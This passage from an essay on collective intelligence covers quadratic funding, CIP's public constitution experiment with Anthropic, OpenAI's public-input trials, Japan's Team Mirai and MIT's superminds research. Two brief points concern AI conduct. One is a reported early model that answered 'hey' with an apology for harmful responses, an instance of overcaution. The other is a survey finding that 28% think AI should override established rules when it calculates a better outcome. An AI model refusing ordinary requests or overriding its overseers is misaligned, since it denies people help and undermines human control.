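The rounds had already been shrinking. By Gitcoin's figures, round 20 distributed about $2.2 million and round 21, in August 2024, about $933,000. Round 24 tried six ways to allocate money, and its quadratic part drew about 1,286 donors. Kevin Owocki, a co-founder who returned to lead the organisation, wrote in the discussion of the *Gitcoin DAO 2026 Budget Request* that quadratic funding had created "$70m in outcomes" during his first period in charge. He also said Gitcoin should consider winding down if it could not pay for new experiments.

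In early 2026 Gitcoin's chief of staff proposed ending its Grants programme. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) outlined smaller campaigns for defensive technology, a cause Buterin promotes. Organisers would choose which projects could enter and pay them as they reached agreed milestones. The options for picking winners included an internal committee, a council of experts, and a vote filtered by experts. Gitcoin would also seek a financial return from some of the projects it funded. MathildaDV's budget report for the first quarter confirmed that the old programme would close that spring.

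Quadratic funding paid for a lot of free software that companies had little reason to support. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reports that Gitcoin and two other large Ethereum schemes with different rules have distributed more than $150 million. It lists three problems that remain unsolved after six years of trials: when to pay, whose preferences to count and how to measure what the money achieved. Better identity checks would help only with the second.

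Buterin came to Ethereum hoping to design a provably optimal system of governance, and after about five years he had worked out why no such system can exist. He now estimates that formal rules account for only about 20 per cent of whether governance succeeds, and that the other 80 per cent depends on how people talk to one another before they vote.

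## The Collective Intelligence Project: public input into AI models

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) works mainly on the discussion that comes before a vote, which Buterin thinks matters more than the voting rules. The nonprofit asks the public how AI should behave and tries to get companies and governments to act on the answers. Divya Siddarth, the first author of *How AI Fails Us*, and Saffron Huang founded it with Jasmine Wang in 2023. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its work in 2025, lists Google.org, the Omidyar Network, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders. The last two are better known for supporting work on the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. CIP also counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research as partners, so it works closely with the companies it wants the public to steer.

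### Progress, participation and safety

In its founding paper, CIP argued that people who plan for powerful technologies usually assume they must sacrifice one of three goals: progress, public participation or safety. It called this the "transformative technology trilemma" and described three camps, each of which sacrifices a different goal. Capitalist acceleration gives up safety for progress, and treats the choices of consumers and investors as enough participation. Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation for safety, as China did in its response to Covid. Shared stagnation gives up progress for participation, for example by halting investment in a technology. CIP wanted a fourth path that would achieve all three goals.

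Its other example of technocracy is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which it describes as a call for total global surveillance. But Bostrom argued only that, if some future discovery makes it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, stopping them would require very strong policing and global governance.

Each of CIP's camps gives up one goal for another and keeps a basic amount of the third. This is milder than a true trilemma, which allows any two of the goals but never all three. CIP also thinks, reasonably, that people often assume these trade-offs without checking. Air travel could hardly have grown as it did if it had stayed as dangerous as in the 1920s, and the Nepalese irrigation systems that Ostrom studied produced more food when farmers ran them.

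Some of the conflicts are real, though. Consultation takes time, and a company that waits for it may lose to one that doesn't. The Collective Intelligence Project admits in *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* that it is hard to improve collective intelligence as fast as others improve artificial intelligence. The public also can't debate the details of a new way to make a pathogen without spreading them. And people may want something unsafe, as OpenAI concluded about one request in its 2025 survey. Better institutions could make such conflicts rarer, but someone would still have to decide which goal to put first.

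### Collective Constitutional AI

CIP's first large projects were alignment assemblies, which are structured public deliberations on how AI should behave or be governed. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on false information was also an alignment assembly. CIP's *Global Dialogues* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute as "committed audiences" for the assemblies of 2023 and 2024, meaning they promised to take the results into account. When CIP asked people about more than a hundred possible risks from AI, they most often cited overreliance on systems they do not understand.

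The assembly with Anthropic in 2023 went furthest, because the partners trained a model on its results. Anthropic had developed Constitutional AI, a method in which engineers write a list of principles called a constitution. One model compares two possible answers to each of many prompts and picks the one that fits a principle better. Training then rewards the main model for answers like the ones picked. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its Claude models, with help from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they got members of the public to write another.

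Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match for race, because the survey company did not track it. Recruits also had to say that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted confused and irrelevant statements. The filter probably excluded most people who paid AI little attention. Huang and colleagues thought it would not distort the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of a product takes much less interest than discussing it with friends or family.

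Participants used Polis and had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse. It also removed requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as keeping AI away from people with a criminal record, because a constitution can influence how a model speaks but not who is allowed to use it.

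Polis found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by their Polis score and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it. The votes covered at most about 14 per cent of possible pairs of people and statements, so the ranking near the cut-off is uncertain.

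In this process, a majority in one group could not impose a principle that the other group rejected, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is a little unfair to call it a kind of rule by the majority. A proposal for AI to put the common good before individual rights failed, and so did one for it to put individual liberty first. As a result, the public constitution gives no guidance on which should come first. It also has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles, which leaves the model to decide.

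The researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the finished document overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what AI should do than what it should avoid.

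Finally, Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Anthropic's 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an early model that answered "hey" by apologizing for its previous harmful responses. The engineers had given harmlessness too much weight compared with helpfulness, and had to reduce it. Huang and colleagues report how the final models compared.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
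|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Using public input did not measurably reduce the model's ability, though it may have made the model very slightly less harmless.

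The public model did better in all nine categories of a social bias test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was largest for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the overall difference clear but small. Since there was only one final model for each constitution, chance in training could account for some of the difference.

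Both models' answers to opinion surveys were slightly closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, even though the public model drew on a representative sample. The public model's answers were also two or three percentage points less similar to every political group's than the other model's were, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. It was more forthcoming about facts, though. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer.

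None of these tests measured whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows individual principles.

Newer versions of Claude have long since surpassed the models in the experiment, but one of its results reached a commercial product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and credited this research. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which its staff wrote without a public vote like the one in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic says the new document reflects its current thinking and will evolve.

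Anthropic still asks the public about AI, now on a much larger scale. In June 2026 it published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, of whom 64 per cent feared that AI would lead to job losses and 48 per cent named curing diseases among their top three hopes (Anthropic, 2026). A company can learn from such answers what to worry about, but the 2023 participants supplied principles that were used directly in training.

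### What OpenAI did with its democratic inputs

OpenAI began by offering ten teams $100,000 grants in May 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding, within the law, "what rules AI systems should follow" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). CIP was not one of the ten, but it took part in the programme's early discussions. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Siddarth and Huang gave the opening talk at the OpenAI Forum, the company's venue for such conversations.

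OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports the teams' finding that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and so more favourable to how models behaved. A team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition software worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages. Another team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and who strongly disliked the majority's choices.

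OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. That input could affect the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that early pilots with about 1,000 people had already influenced some changes to it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller trial from August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI warned that it had previously trained the ranking model with data related to human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.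 Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Three of the participants' requests show how OpenAI handled the results. The first led to a change in the Spec, and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) includes the old and new wording. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new version clarified that this applies to any politician, party or campaign, as long as the content is for a broad audience.

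Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a huge scale, and its help page on campaigning prohibits individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews them first. Participation and safety conflict here. OpenAI's decision was reasonable given how persuasive AI has become, and the participants had judged single answers with no reason to consider millions of them.

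The third request was for erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was already inclined to allow it, but postponed the change until it had better safeguards. Two months later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. Rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already had sexually explicit chatbots (Fortune, 2025). The survey may have encouraged OpenAI, but the competition probably mattered more.

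OpenAI has since published its participants' reasons in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Hitzig had earlier developed quadratic funding with Buterin and Weyl. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should avoid religious commentary under one criterion and explain the Islamic context under another. The shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and here it drops both. Scores based on the criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two new answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria for diagnosing models, and stress that these represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

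Public input has a limited role in shaping OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public criticism, feedback forms and "democratic inputs" among the sources of past changes. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. In 2025, the company said it was less likely to adopt public proposals that affected rules with higher authority in the Spec. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults such as tone, which users can often change, and the least over rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override.

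### Global Dialogues

CIP moved from single assemblies to a regular worldwide consultation, Global Dialogues, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CIP recruits participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. They spend 15 to 60 minutes on a platform called Remesh, answering questions and responding to one another's views. CIP held six dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries.

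In *Democracy and AI*, CIP reports that participants everywhere worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted AI systems to explain their decisions and give people a way to challenge them. Some of the other answers are less comfortable for an organisation that promotes democracy:

- 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.
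- 28 per cent thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.
- 47 per cent said that talking to chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs.
- 13.7 per cent knew someone who had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI.

The first answer may reflect people's views of local politicians more than their views of AI. The second is a minority view, but it is common enough to cast doubt on the hope that participation and safety go together. If CIP ever gave the public a binding vote on AI, more than a quarter of voters might start out willing to let AI overrule them.

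CIP calls Global Dialogues the most representative system of its kind. It may be, but people who take paid online surveys are not typical of the world's population, and OpenAI's grantees had found that online recruits were unusually keen on AI. The national samples are also small. If participants were spread evenly over six dialogues and 70 countries, each dialogue would have about 24 people from each country. That is enough to notice a concern shared across countries, but too few to tell what Kenyans or Brazilians think.

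CIP says that Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry, and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also says that governments on three continents drew on the findings in advisory reports and plans for buying AI. CIP does not name any product changes or purchases that resulted.

### Weval and Community Models

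Weval, the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) evaluation platform, is meant to turn people's opinions into tests of AI models. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* explains that people who know a subject write a "blueprint" containing prompts and a marking scheme for the answers. Weval gives the prompts to different models and combines the results into public rankings. A nurse or a lawyer can contribute without knowing how to program.

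Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, CIP worked with Factum and other local groups to test AI models on practical questions that voters might ask. Most models gave generic and irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included details of the local situation. An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed this, because developers in California have little reason to ask how a Sri Lankan council election works.

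Weval also has a test of political bias. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce its 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and more than 70 per cent of people across the political groups agreed on what counts as bias. As with the 2023 constitution, the aim was to find common ground. The test has the practical advantage that outsiders can run it on any model they can use, whereas a constitution needs a developer willing to train a model on it.

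Community Models made the constitutional experiment more local by letting a group write principles for its own model. CIP does not include it in its review of 2025 or its plans for 2026. CIP's local work is now mainly evaluation. The largest example is Samiksha, a project in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for data work. Karya's workers wrote more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages about health, farming, education and law, and people assessed the answers more than 100,000 times.

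For 2026, CIP planned to extend Samiksha to more states and, with Anthropic and Karya, to test AI advice for Indian farmers. It also announced a set of tests for truthfulness and good-faith reasoning, and another for "digital twins", AI models that stand in for people or groups. The digital twin tests seem particularly necessary if AI representatives are to deliberate for the people they imitate. CIP's own research found that language models are fragile and biased when they mark other models' answers, so tests on this scale will still need many human markers.

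### Consultation without power

In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation and classed consultation as a form of "tokenism", because officials who listen may still do as they like. The AI companies' consultations fit this description. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make, and according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company kept final authority. The changes that can be traced to public input are small: one principle about disability in Claude 3, and some rewording of OpenAI's rules.

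The charge is that consultation can be worse than useless, because a company can cite it to make its own decisions look democratic. Huang and colleagues themselves warned that their method did not cover how AI companies are organised and governed, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those questions. Outsiders could not easily take over even the part it did cover. Anthropic admits in its post that the team might not have managed the training without constant help from the engineers who invented the training method.

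CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* describes democracy as more than deliberation, public input or elections. CIP had already said in its founding paper that understanding the public's values was only half the task, and that institutions had to be able to act on them. It suggested that organisations could elect their boards democratically, or give a board seat to a collective decision process. It also planned a "CI Corporation", a type of company that would limit investors' returns. These ideas address Arnstein's concern much better than a survey does, but CIP's review of 2025 does not mention them. CIP has made far more progress in collecting opinions than in changing who decides, and it concedes in the review that "usable leverage remains limited".

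Making the results binding would not suit these surveys, just as it would not have suited vTaiwan. The alternative is a public reply that gives reasons. OpenAI came close to this in 2025, when it published what it had adopted and what it had declined, but it did so voluntarily and can stop at any time.

CIP now tries to influence AI developers through their customers. Its goal is that by 2027 several governments and AI companies will use Global Dialogues and Weval when they decide which models to release or buy. If a health ministry refused to buy a model until it passed Samiksha's tests, Karya's workers would have real influence over the developer, whatever the developer thought of their opinions. CIP says India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka have already received independent assessments for this purpose, but it gives no example of a government that bought or rejected a model because of one.

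## Japan: broad listening and Team Mirai

The Collective Intelligence Project can only ask companies and governments to act on the opinions it gathers, but in Japan people with similar ideas ran for office. Takahiro Anno, the leader of Team Mirai ("Team Future"), built his campaigns on broad listening, the practice of collecting opinions from large numbers of people and using AI to sort and summarise them for decision makers. The term reverses "broadcasting". In *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*, Hirokazu Nishio, a programmer who worked on Anno's first campaign, explains that radio could carry one voice to a great many people by the 1930s, but nobody could take in that many voices at once until language models could summarise them.

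### From comments to a map

Anno's team used Talk to the City, an open-source program that the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, has developed since 2023. The organiser starts with a file of comments from a survey, social media or transcribed interviews. The institute's *Process Card* (2024) assumes that organisers can reach a representative sample. An open call on the internet does not produce one, and one person can send many comments.

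A language model then splits each comment into separate claims. If someone writes that she can't take evening shifts because the last bus leaves at nine, and that the local nursery is full, the model should extract one claim about buses and another about nurseries. But it may drop a claim or misread a joke. When the institute tested the program on interviews with former prisoners in Michigan, the model extracted 529 claims. The institute flagged 26 of them as faulty and removed 15. The model also used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. Checking the extracted claims doesn't reveal any that the model left out.

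Next, the software places each claim on a map according to its meaning. According to Nishio in *Talk to the City*, it uses two standard methods, UMAP, which reduces long lists of numbers to a few dimensions, and HDBSCAN, which finds areas where points are densely packed. Polis groups people who vote alike, whereas Talk to the City groups sentences about the same subject. "Cut the consumption tax" and "keep the consumption tax" may therefore appear side by side, and an original idea may have no neighbours.

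The model also names and summarises each group, following instructions that the organiser can edit. The organiser can set the number of groups, suggest their themes and decide how readily the program merges similar claims. The claim about the late bus might be placed under "infrastructure" if there are five groups, but might have its own heading if there are fifty. The institute estimated that up to a tenth of the opinions in its reports repeated another opinion or were filed under the wrong topic.

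Finally, the organiser publishes the map with the quotations behind it, so that a sceptical reader can compare a summary with what people wrote. The whole process usually costs less than $10 for about a hundred paragraph-long answers. The size of a group shows how often people raised a subject, not how many agree, so the organiser can't calculate a bridging score without also collecting votes. When Anno asked what the program still lacked, Nishio replied in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization* that people who had looked at a scatterplot had nowhere to meet and talk about it.

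### From the *Plurality* book to the governor's race

The link to Tang is well documented. In *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu Nishio*, Nishio (2024) says he became interested in Talk to the City after Tang presented it in Seoul in December 2023. In May 2024 he tried it on comments about AI and copyright from 2,013 people, which yielded 5,957 separate opinions. In *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*, Nishio recalls that Anno contacted him on 13 May, a week before the English book's launch. Anno had read the Japanese translation Nishio had put online and found it helpful. Nishio introduced him to Haruyuki Seki, a civic tech organiser, who brought up Talk to the City in the conversation that followed.

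Anno also consulted Tang before he announced that he would stand for governor of Tokyo. Nishio's *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo*, a machine translation that misreads Anno's surname, reproduces the announcement, in which Anno quotes Tang's praise for his combination of broad listening, Japan's personal identity numbers and the spirit of open source. Two years later, a reporter saw Tang's line "plurality is here" on the whiteboard in Anno's parliamentary office (*The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). RadicalxChange therefore has good grounds for claiming that the book inspired the party. But Anno had founded a chatbot company in 2016, and he would probably have found some political use for AI without the book.

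Anno put his manifesto on GitHub, where anyone could propose a change, and his team updated it from version 1.0 to 2.0 before election day. A program called AI Anno answered voters' questions about it. In July 2024 he finished fifth of 56 candidates. Nishio (2024), in *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*, reports that he won 154,638 votes, or 2.3 per cent, and that no candidate in their thirties had ever won more.

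Nishio's *Discussion of methodology vs. value equation* preserves a comment by Masatoshi Adachi, who says he had promoted similar projects in Japan earlier. Adachi thought GitHub suited arguments about methods but not conflicts between values. I think he was right. Strangers can improve a plan to shorten nursery waiting lists by editing it line by line, as long as they all want shorter lists. But editing can't settle whether nurseries deserve the money more than pensioners do, and on GitHub the document's owner decides which edits to accept.

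### Tokyo's plan for the 2050s

Governor Yuriko Koike won the election and soon began using her rival Anno's method. According to the governor's press material, Anno became an adviser on 13 November 2024 to GovTech Tokyo, the body that modernises the city's digital services, to help with broad listening. The city asked what Tokyo should be like in the 2050s and took answers by web form, email, post and a hashtag on X. It received 27,915 opinions in four weeks.

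The answers changed how the city organised its strategy. *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング*, a set of notes on the project, explains that earlier plans had no category for tourism. So many people wrote about it under "culture and entertainment" that officials gave it its own field. They also added a field for young people and split "children" into children and child-rearing. The Tokyo government describes the exercise as a way to discover what residents care about, though it counted everyone who wrote in as a resident, wherever they lived. The city left out taxes and electoral rules because the national government decides those. New fields can affect which problems get a budget, but the city did not trace any particular spending decision to the exercise.

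Tokyo then held an ordinary public consultation on the draft strategy, which drew 261 submissions. Broad listening had drawn about a hundred times as many responses, partly because it asked an easier question. But everyone who commented on the draft got a reply, however bland, while people whose opinions were plotted as dots on the broad listening map got none. For example, when someone asked for a city-run children's centre in Tama, the western part of Tokyo, the city published a reply saying it would keep the opinion for future reference.

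### A party with its own engineers

In January 2025 Anno launched Digital Democracy 2030. In slides for a government council, he described it as a neutral project to build open-source tools for broad listening, large online discussions and tracking political money. He founded Team Mirai that May and won its first seat in July, in the upper house. Asia Times (2026) reports that on 8 February 2026 the party won 3.97 million votes (6.9 per cent) and eleven seats in the lower house. The party had hoped for five. All eleven came from proportional representation, which allocates seats by each party's share of the vote.

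A single seat in 2025 brought the party about $1 million in public funding, which Anno used to hire engineers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), who spoke to Anno, report in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* that the sum rose to about $5 million after the 2026 election.

| Tool | What it is for | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Manifesto chatbot | Voters ask about the party's policies and suggest changes | Nearly 39,000 questions and 6,200 suggestions by February 2026 |
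| AI Interviewer | A chatbot explains an issue, asks about the voter's experience and challenges her reasoning | About 8,000 hours of conversation since 2025 |
| Mirai Gikai ("Future Assembly") | Citizens read plain summaries of bills and send in opinions | Lawmakers have used the opinions in parliamentary questions |
| Marumie ("in plain view") | Anyone can see where political money comes from and goes | The ruling party has agreed to use it |
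| Action Board | Volunteers take on campaign tasks, with features borrowed from games | About 100,000 actions a day before the 2026 election |

Anno calls Team Mirai a "utility party", meaning that it supplies political infrastructure for everyone, and any party may use its software for free. He told Sanders and Schneier that the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the past seventy years, had agreed to start using Mirai Gikai and Marumie. Tang has said the LDP and the two largest opposition parties all use broad listening. If other parties keep using it, that may matter more than Team Mirai's seats, and Anno told Jo he would count it as the greatest success of all.

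### What public input changed

Anno gave Jo two examples of public influence. The party revised its manifesto during the 2026 campaign after members of the public proposed changes. Its lawmakers have also put opinions from Mirai Gikai to ministers in parliament, and Anno says the ministers' answers moved policy. He did not name a specific clause or bill. The party could easily publish how many of the 6,200 suggestions it accepted, how many it rejected and why, because it keeps its manifesto on GitHub and so already has most of the record.

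Public input did not change Team Mirai's position on the consumption tax, the biggest issue of the election. The other main parties promised to cut or suspend the tax on food. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions about the tax but kept its plan to leave the rate alone, give families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. Anno argued that the tax pays for pensions and health care, that a cut helps high earners most because they spend most, and that a later government would struggle to raise the rate again.

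In August 2026 the cabinet nevertheless decided to lower the tax on food from 8 to 1 per cent for two years. The news site J-CAST ニュース reported Anno's objection that shops would pass on at most 70 per cent of the cut. At that rate, a shopper would save 49 yen instead of 70 on groceries that cost 1,000 yen before tax.

A party is entitled to listen to people and disagree with them. Voters would have little reason to trust a party that changed its tax policy whenever a new cluster of opinions appeared on a map. But this means the party's leaders still make the decisions, as they did before the tools were introduced.

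Team Mirai's clearest effects on legislation have come from bargaining. The governing coalition is a few votes short of a majority in the upper house. Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the coalition added an information technology provision to a bill to create a secondary capital, and Team Mirai agreed to vote for the bill although the other opposition parties opposed it. In the same session, the party joined the Communists and the Centrist Reform Alliance on a bill for a survey on a planned rise in patients' medical costs. It also worked with Sanseito, a party of the new right, on a bill to ban corporate donations. A lawmaker from another opposition party complained that Team Mirai was too inexperienced to see that it was serving the coalition's interests.

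It may also have helped to modernise parliament. Its new members found in February that some rooms did not allow laptops or tablets. In July Anno and lawmakers from six other parties proposed allowing them in the main chamber, among other reforms, and by late October the LDP had drafted a similar proposal on tablets. J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」 7月には超党派で提言* (2026) quotes Anno's response to the LDP proposal on X, roughly "Woooooah".

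### Why nearly four million people voted for it

Most of Team Mirai's supporters can hardly have used the technology that made the party famous, so using it probably isn't what won them over. The manifesto chatbot received only one suggestion for every 640 votes, and the total time people spent with the AI Interviewer comes to about seven seconds per vote. Supporters may still have liked the idea of a party that listens, or of one run by people who understand computers.

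The party's tax policy is a better explanation. Analysts told the New York Times that its contrarian stance on issues such as the consumption tax was a critical reason for its success. Voters who thought cutting the tax was irresponsible had few other parties to choose from. Tone probably helped too. Tobias Harris, who runs the advisory firm Japan Foresight, pointed to a problem-solving approach that was "neither left nor right". The party won 11 per cent of voters with no party loyalty, well above its share of the whole electorate. This evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered, because the same candidates offered the tax policy, the calm manner and the software together.

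Sanders and Schneier associate Team Mirai with young, urban voters. Exit polls support "urban" more than "young", since the party did particularly well among city residents in their forties and fifties. People of that age pay a lot in social insurance contributions, so the party's promise to lower these contributions may have mattered as much as driverless buses did. The party had only about 2,600 registered members at the time.

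Although Team Mirai is devoted to broad listening, it also spends a good deal on advertising. Its headquarters spent 186 million yen in 2025, including 41 million (22 per cent) on online advertisements, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026). Those figures cover the year the party won its first seat, not the 2026 election.

### Engineers in charge

Asia Times approvingly calls the party's approach technocratic and likens it to that of Singapore's ruling party. Weyl and Tang, however, use "Technocracy" for one of the two ideologies they oppose. Critics could point out that only three of the party's 14 candidates in February were women and that many had degrees from leading universities. They could also cite Aoi Furukawa, one of the winners, who sees parallels between coding and writing legislation, and a campaign brochure that urged "Make slow politics fast".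 But Team Mirai seeks votes, publishes its code and invites corrections, so it is far from rule by a few engineers whom nobody can remove.

Critics can fairly object to the speed of broad listening, though. After the governor's race, someone from Liquitous, a company that supplies similar software to Japanese municipalities, wondered in a post whether efficient technology should shorten the democratic process. Nishio kept a copy. People sometimes change their minds because a long discussion makes them keep listening to one another. In a chatbot interview, they don't have to listen to neighbours who disagree, or even meet them.

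I worry more about the power of whoever runs the software. A minister who receives 28,000 comments as a map with ten headings will mostly remember the headings. An official who dislikes a subject could remove its heading by asking for fewer groups, without deleting any comments. To detect this, outsiders need the comments and the exact instructions given to the model, as well as the open code. A rival party could then run the program again with different settings and check whether the same main concerns appear.

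People who send many comments can distort the map too. Anno acknowledges that one person can currently post any number of opinions on Mirai Gikai, and he plans to check users against Japan's identity numbers. This would stop duplicates, but it would also tie political opinions to a government number unless the party separates the two carefully.

In the autumn of 2026 Team Mirai was also open about its own work. At the end of October it published 77 internal targets for the quarter, marking four as achieved and 44 as on track (日本時事新聞, *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開 10〜12月期の77項目、「達成」4件・「順調」44件*, 2026). In September, reporters had asked Anno whether he had been offered a cabinet post. J-CAST ニュース quotes him as saying that nobody had called and that his response would depend on the offer.

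A change to the electoral system could hurt the party more than any rival's software. In late October, negotiators for the LDP and two other parties agreed on a plan to abolish 31 of the lower house's proportional seats. According to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026), Anno welcomed the plan's counting formula, which would bring seats closer to vote shares, but opposed the cut, saying it would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to get in.

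## Superminds and Big Mind: research on human-machine groups

Team Mirai's engineers assume that citizens and software can govern better together than either could alone. Thomas Malone, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Geoff Mulgan, then head of the British innovation foundation Nesta, had already built research programmes around a broader version of this idea. Malone and his colleagues have since produced some of the best evidence against it, at least for the way people usually work with AI.

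### Malone: computers in the group

Malone published his book *Superminds* in 2018. *How Human-Computer 'Superminds' Are Redefining the Future of Work*, his article in MIT Sloan Management Review that year, defined a supermind as a group of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. He sorted superminds by how they reach decisions. In a hierarchy, people with authority decide and others follow. Democracies vote, markets depend on deals that both sides accept, and communities rely on shared norms and on their members' concern for their reputations. Principus' summary of the book, *Thomas W. Malone*, describes a fifth type, the ecosystem, where the outcome depends on who has the most power and the greatest ability to survive. Most real cases mix several types. Taiwan's dispute over Uber, for example, involved a ministry, a legislature, a market for rides and the g0v community.

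Malone wanted designers to start with such groups and add computers to them. In *Superminds*, an interview with Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), he called this a move from "humans in the loop" to "computers in the group". A computer could be a tool such as a spreadsheet, an assistant with some initiative, or a peer. He and Yiftach Nagar let programs trade alongside people in a market that predicted the next play in American football games. He added that some computers are already managers, giving the example of traffic lights, which replaced police officers at busy junctions and which people accept.

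He thought people overestimated AI because it is easy to imagine, and underestimated what he called hyperconnectivity, which links people in new ways and on a huge scale. He told Baskin, in *In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*, that human-level AI was probably many decades away. Vernor Vinge, who had expected superhuman minds by 2030, still praised the book.

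Malone gave three reasons why people would stay useful for the foreseeable future: general intelligence, skill with other people, and the ability to work in unpredictable places, such as under a kitchen sink. The first reason has weakened the most since 2019, when he could still say that a five-year-old had more general intelligence than any computer program. But he also warned against claiming that there were particular things computers would never be able to do.

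### Climate CoLab

In 2009, Malone's centre at MIT launched Climate CoLab, a website where anyone could propose ways to deal with climate change. MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Climate CoLab* explains that the organisers split the problem into many small contests and let people reuse one another's entries. A plan for a whole country might combine one team's proposal for buildings with another's for transport.

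Expert judges and members picked more than 150 promising proposals from over a hundred contests. The chosen ideas were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to come from people with less experience in the field and no graduate schooling. The difference is small, but it supports the hope that asking a wide range of people will turn up ideas that specialists miss.

By August 2022 Climate CoLab had 120,000 members and had held 111 contests, according to MIT Sloan's *MIT Center for Collective Intelligence’s Climate CoLab spins out* (2022). It then moved to InnoCentive, Wazoku's crowdsourcing platform. The contests seem to have stopped well before the move, since the timeline in InnoCentive's *History and Philosophy* shows none launched after 2017. The old website is now a read-only archive, as Climate CoLab's *Migration to Wazoku Crowd and read-only mode* explains. MIT lists the World Bank and Nike among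 the contest sponsors, but does not say how many winning proposals were carried out.

### Mulgan: the functions of thought

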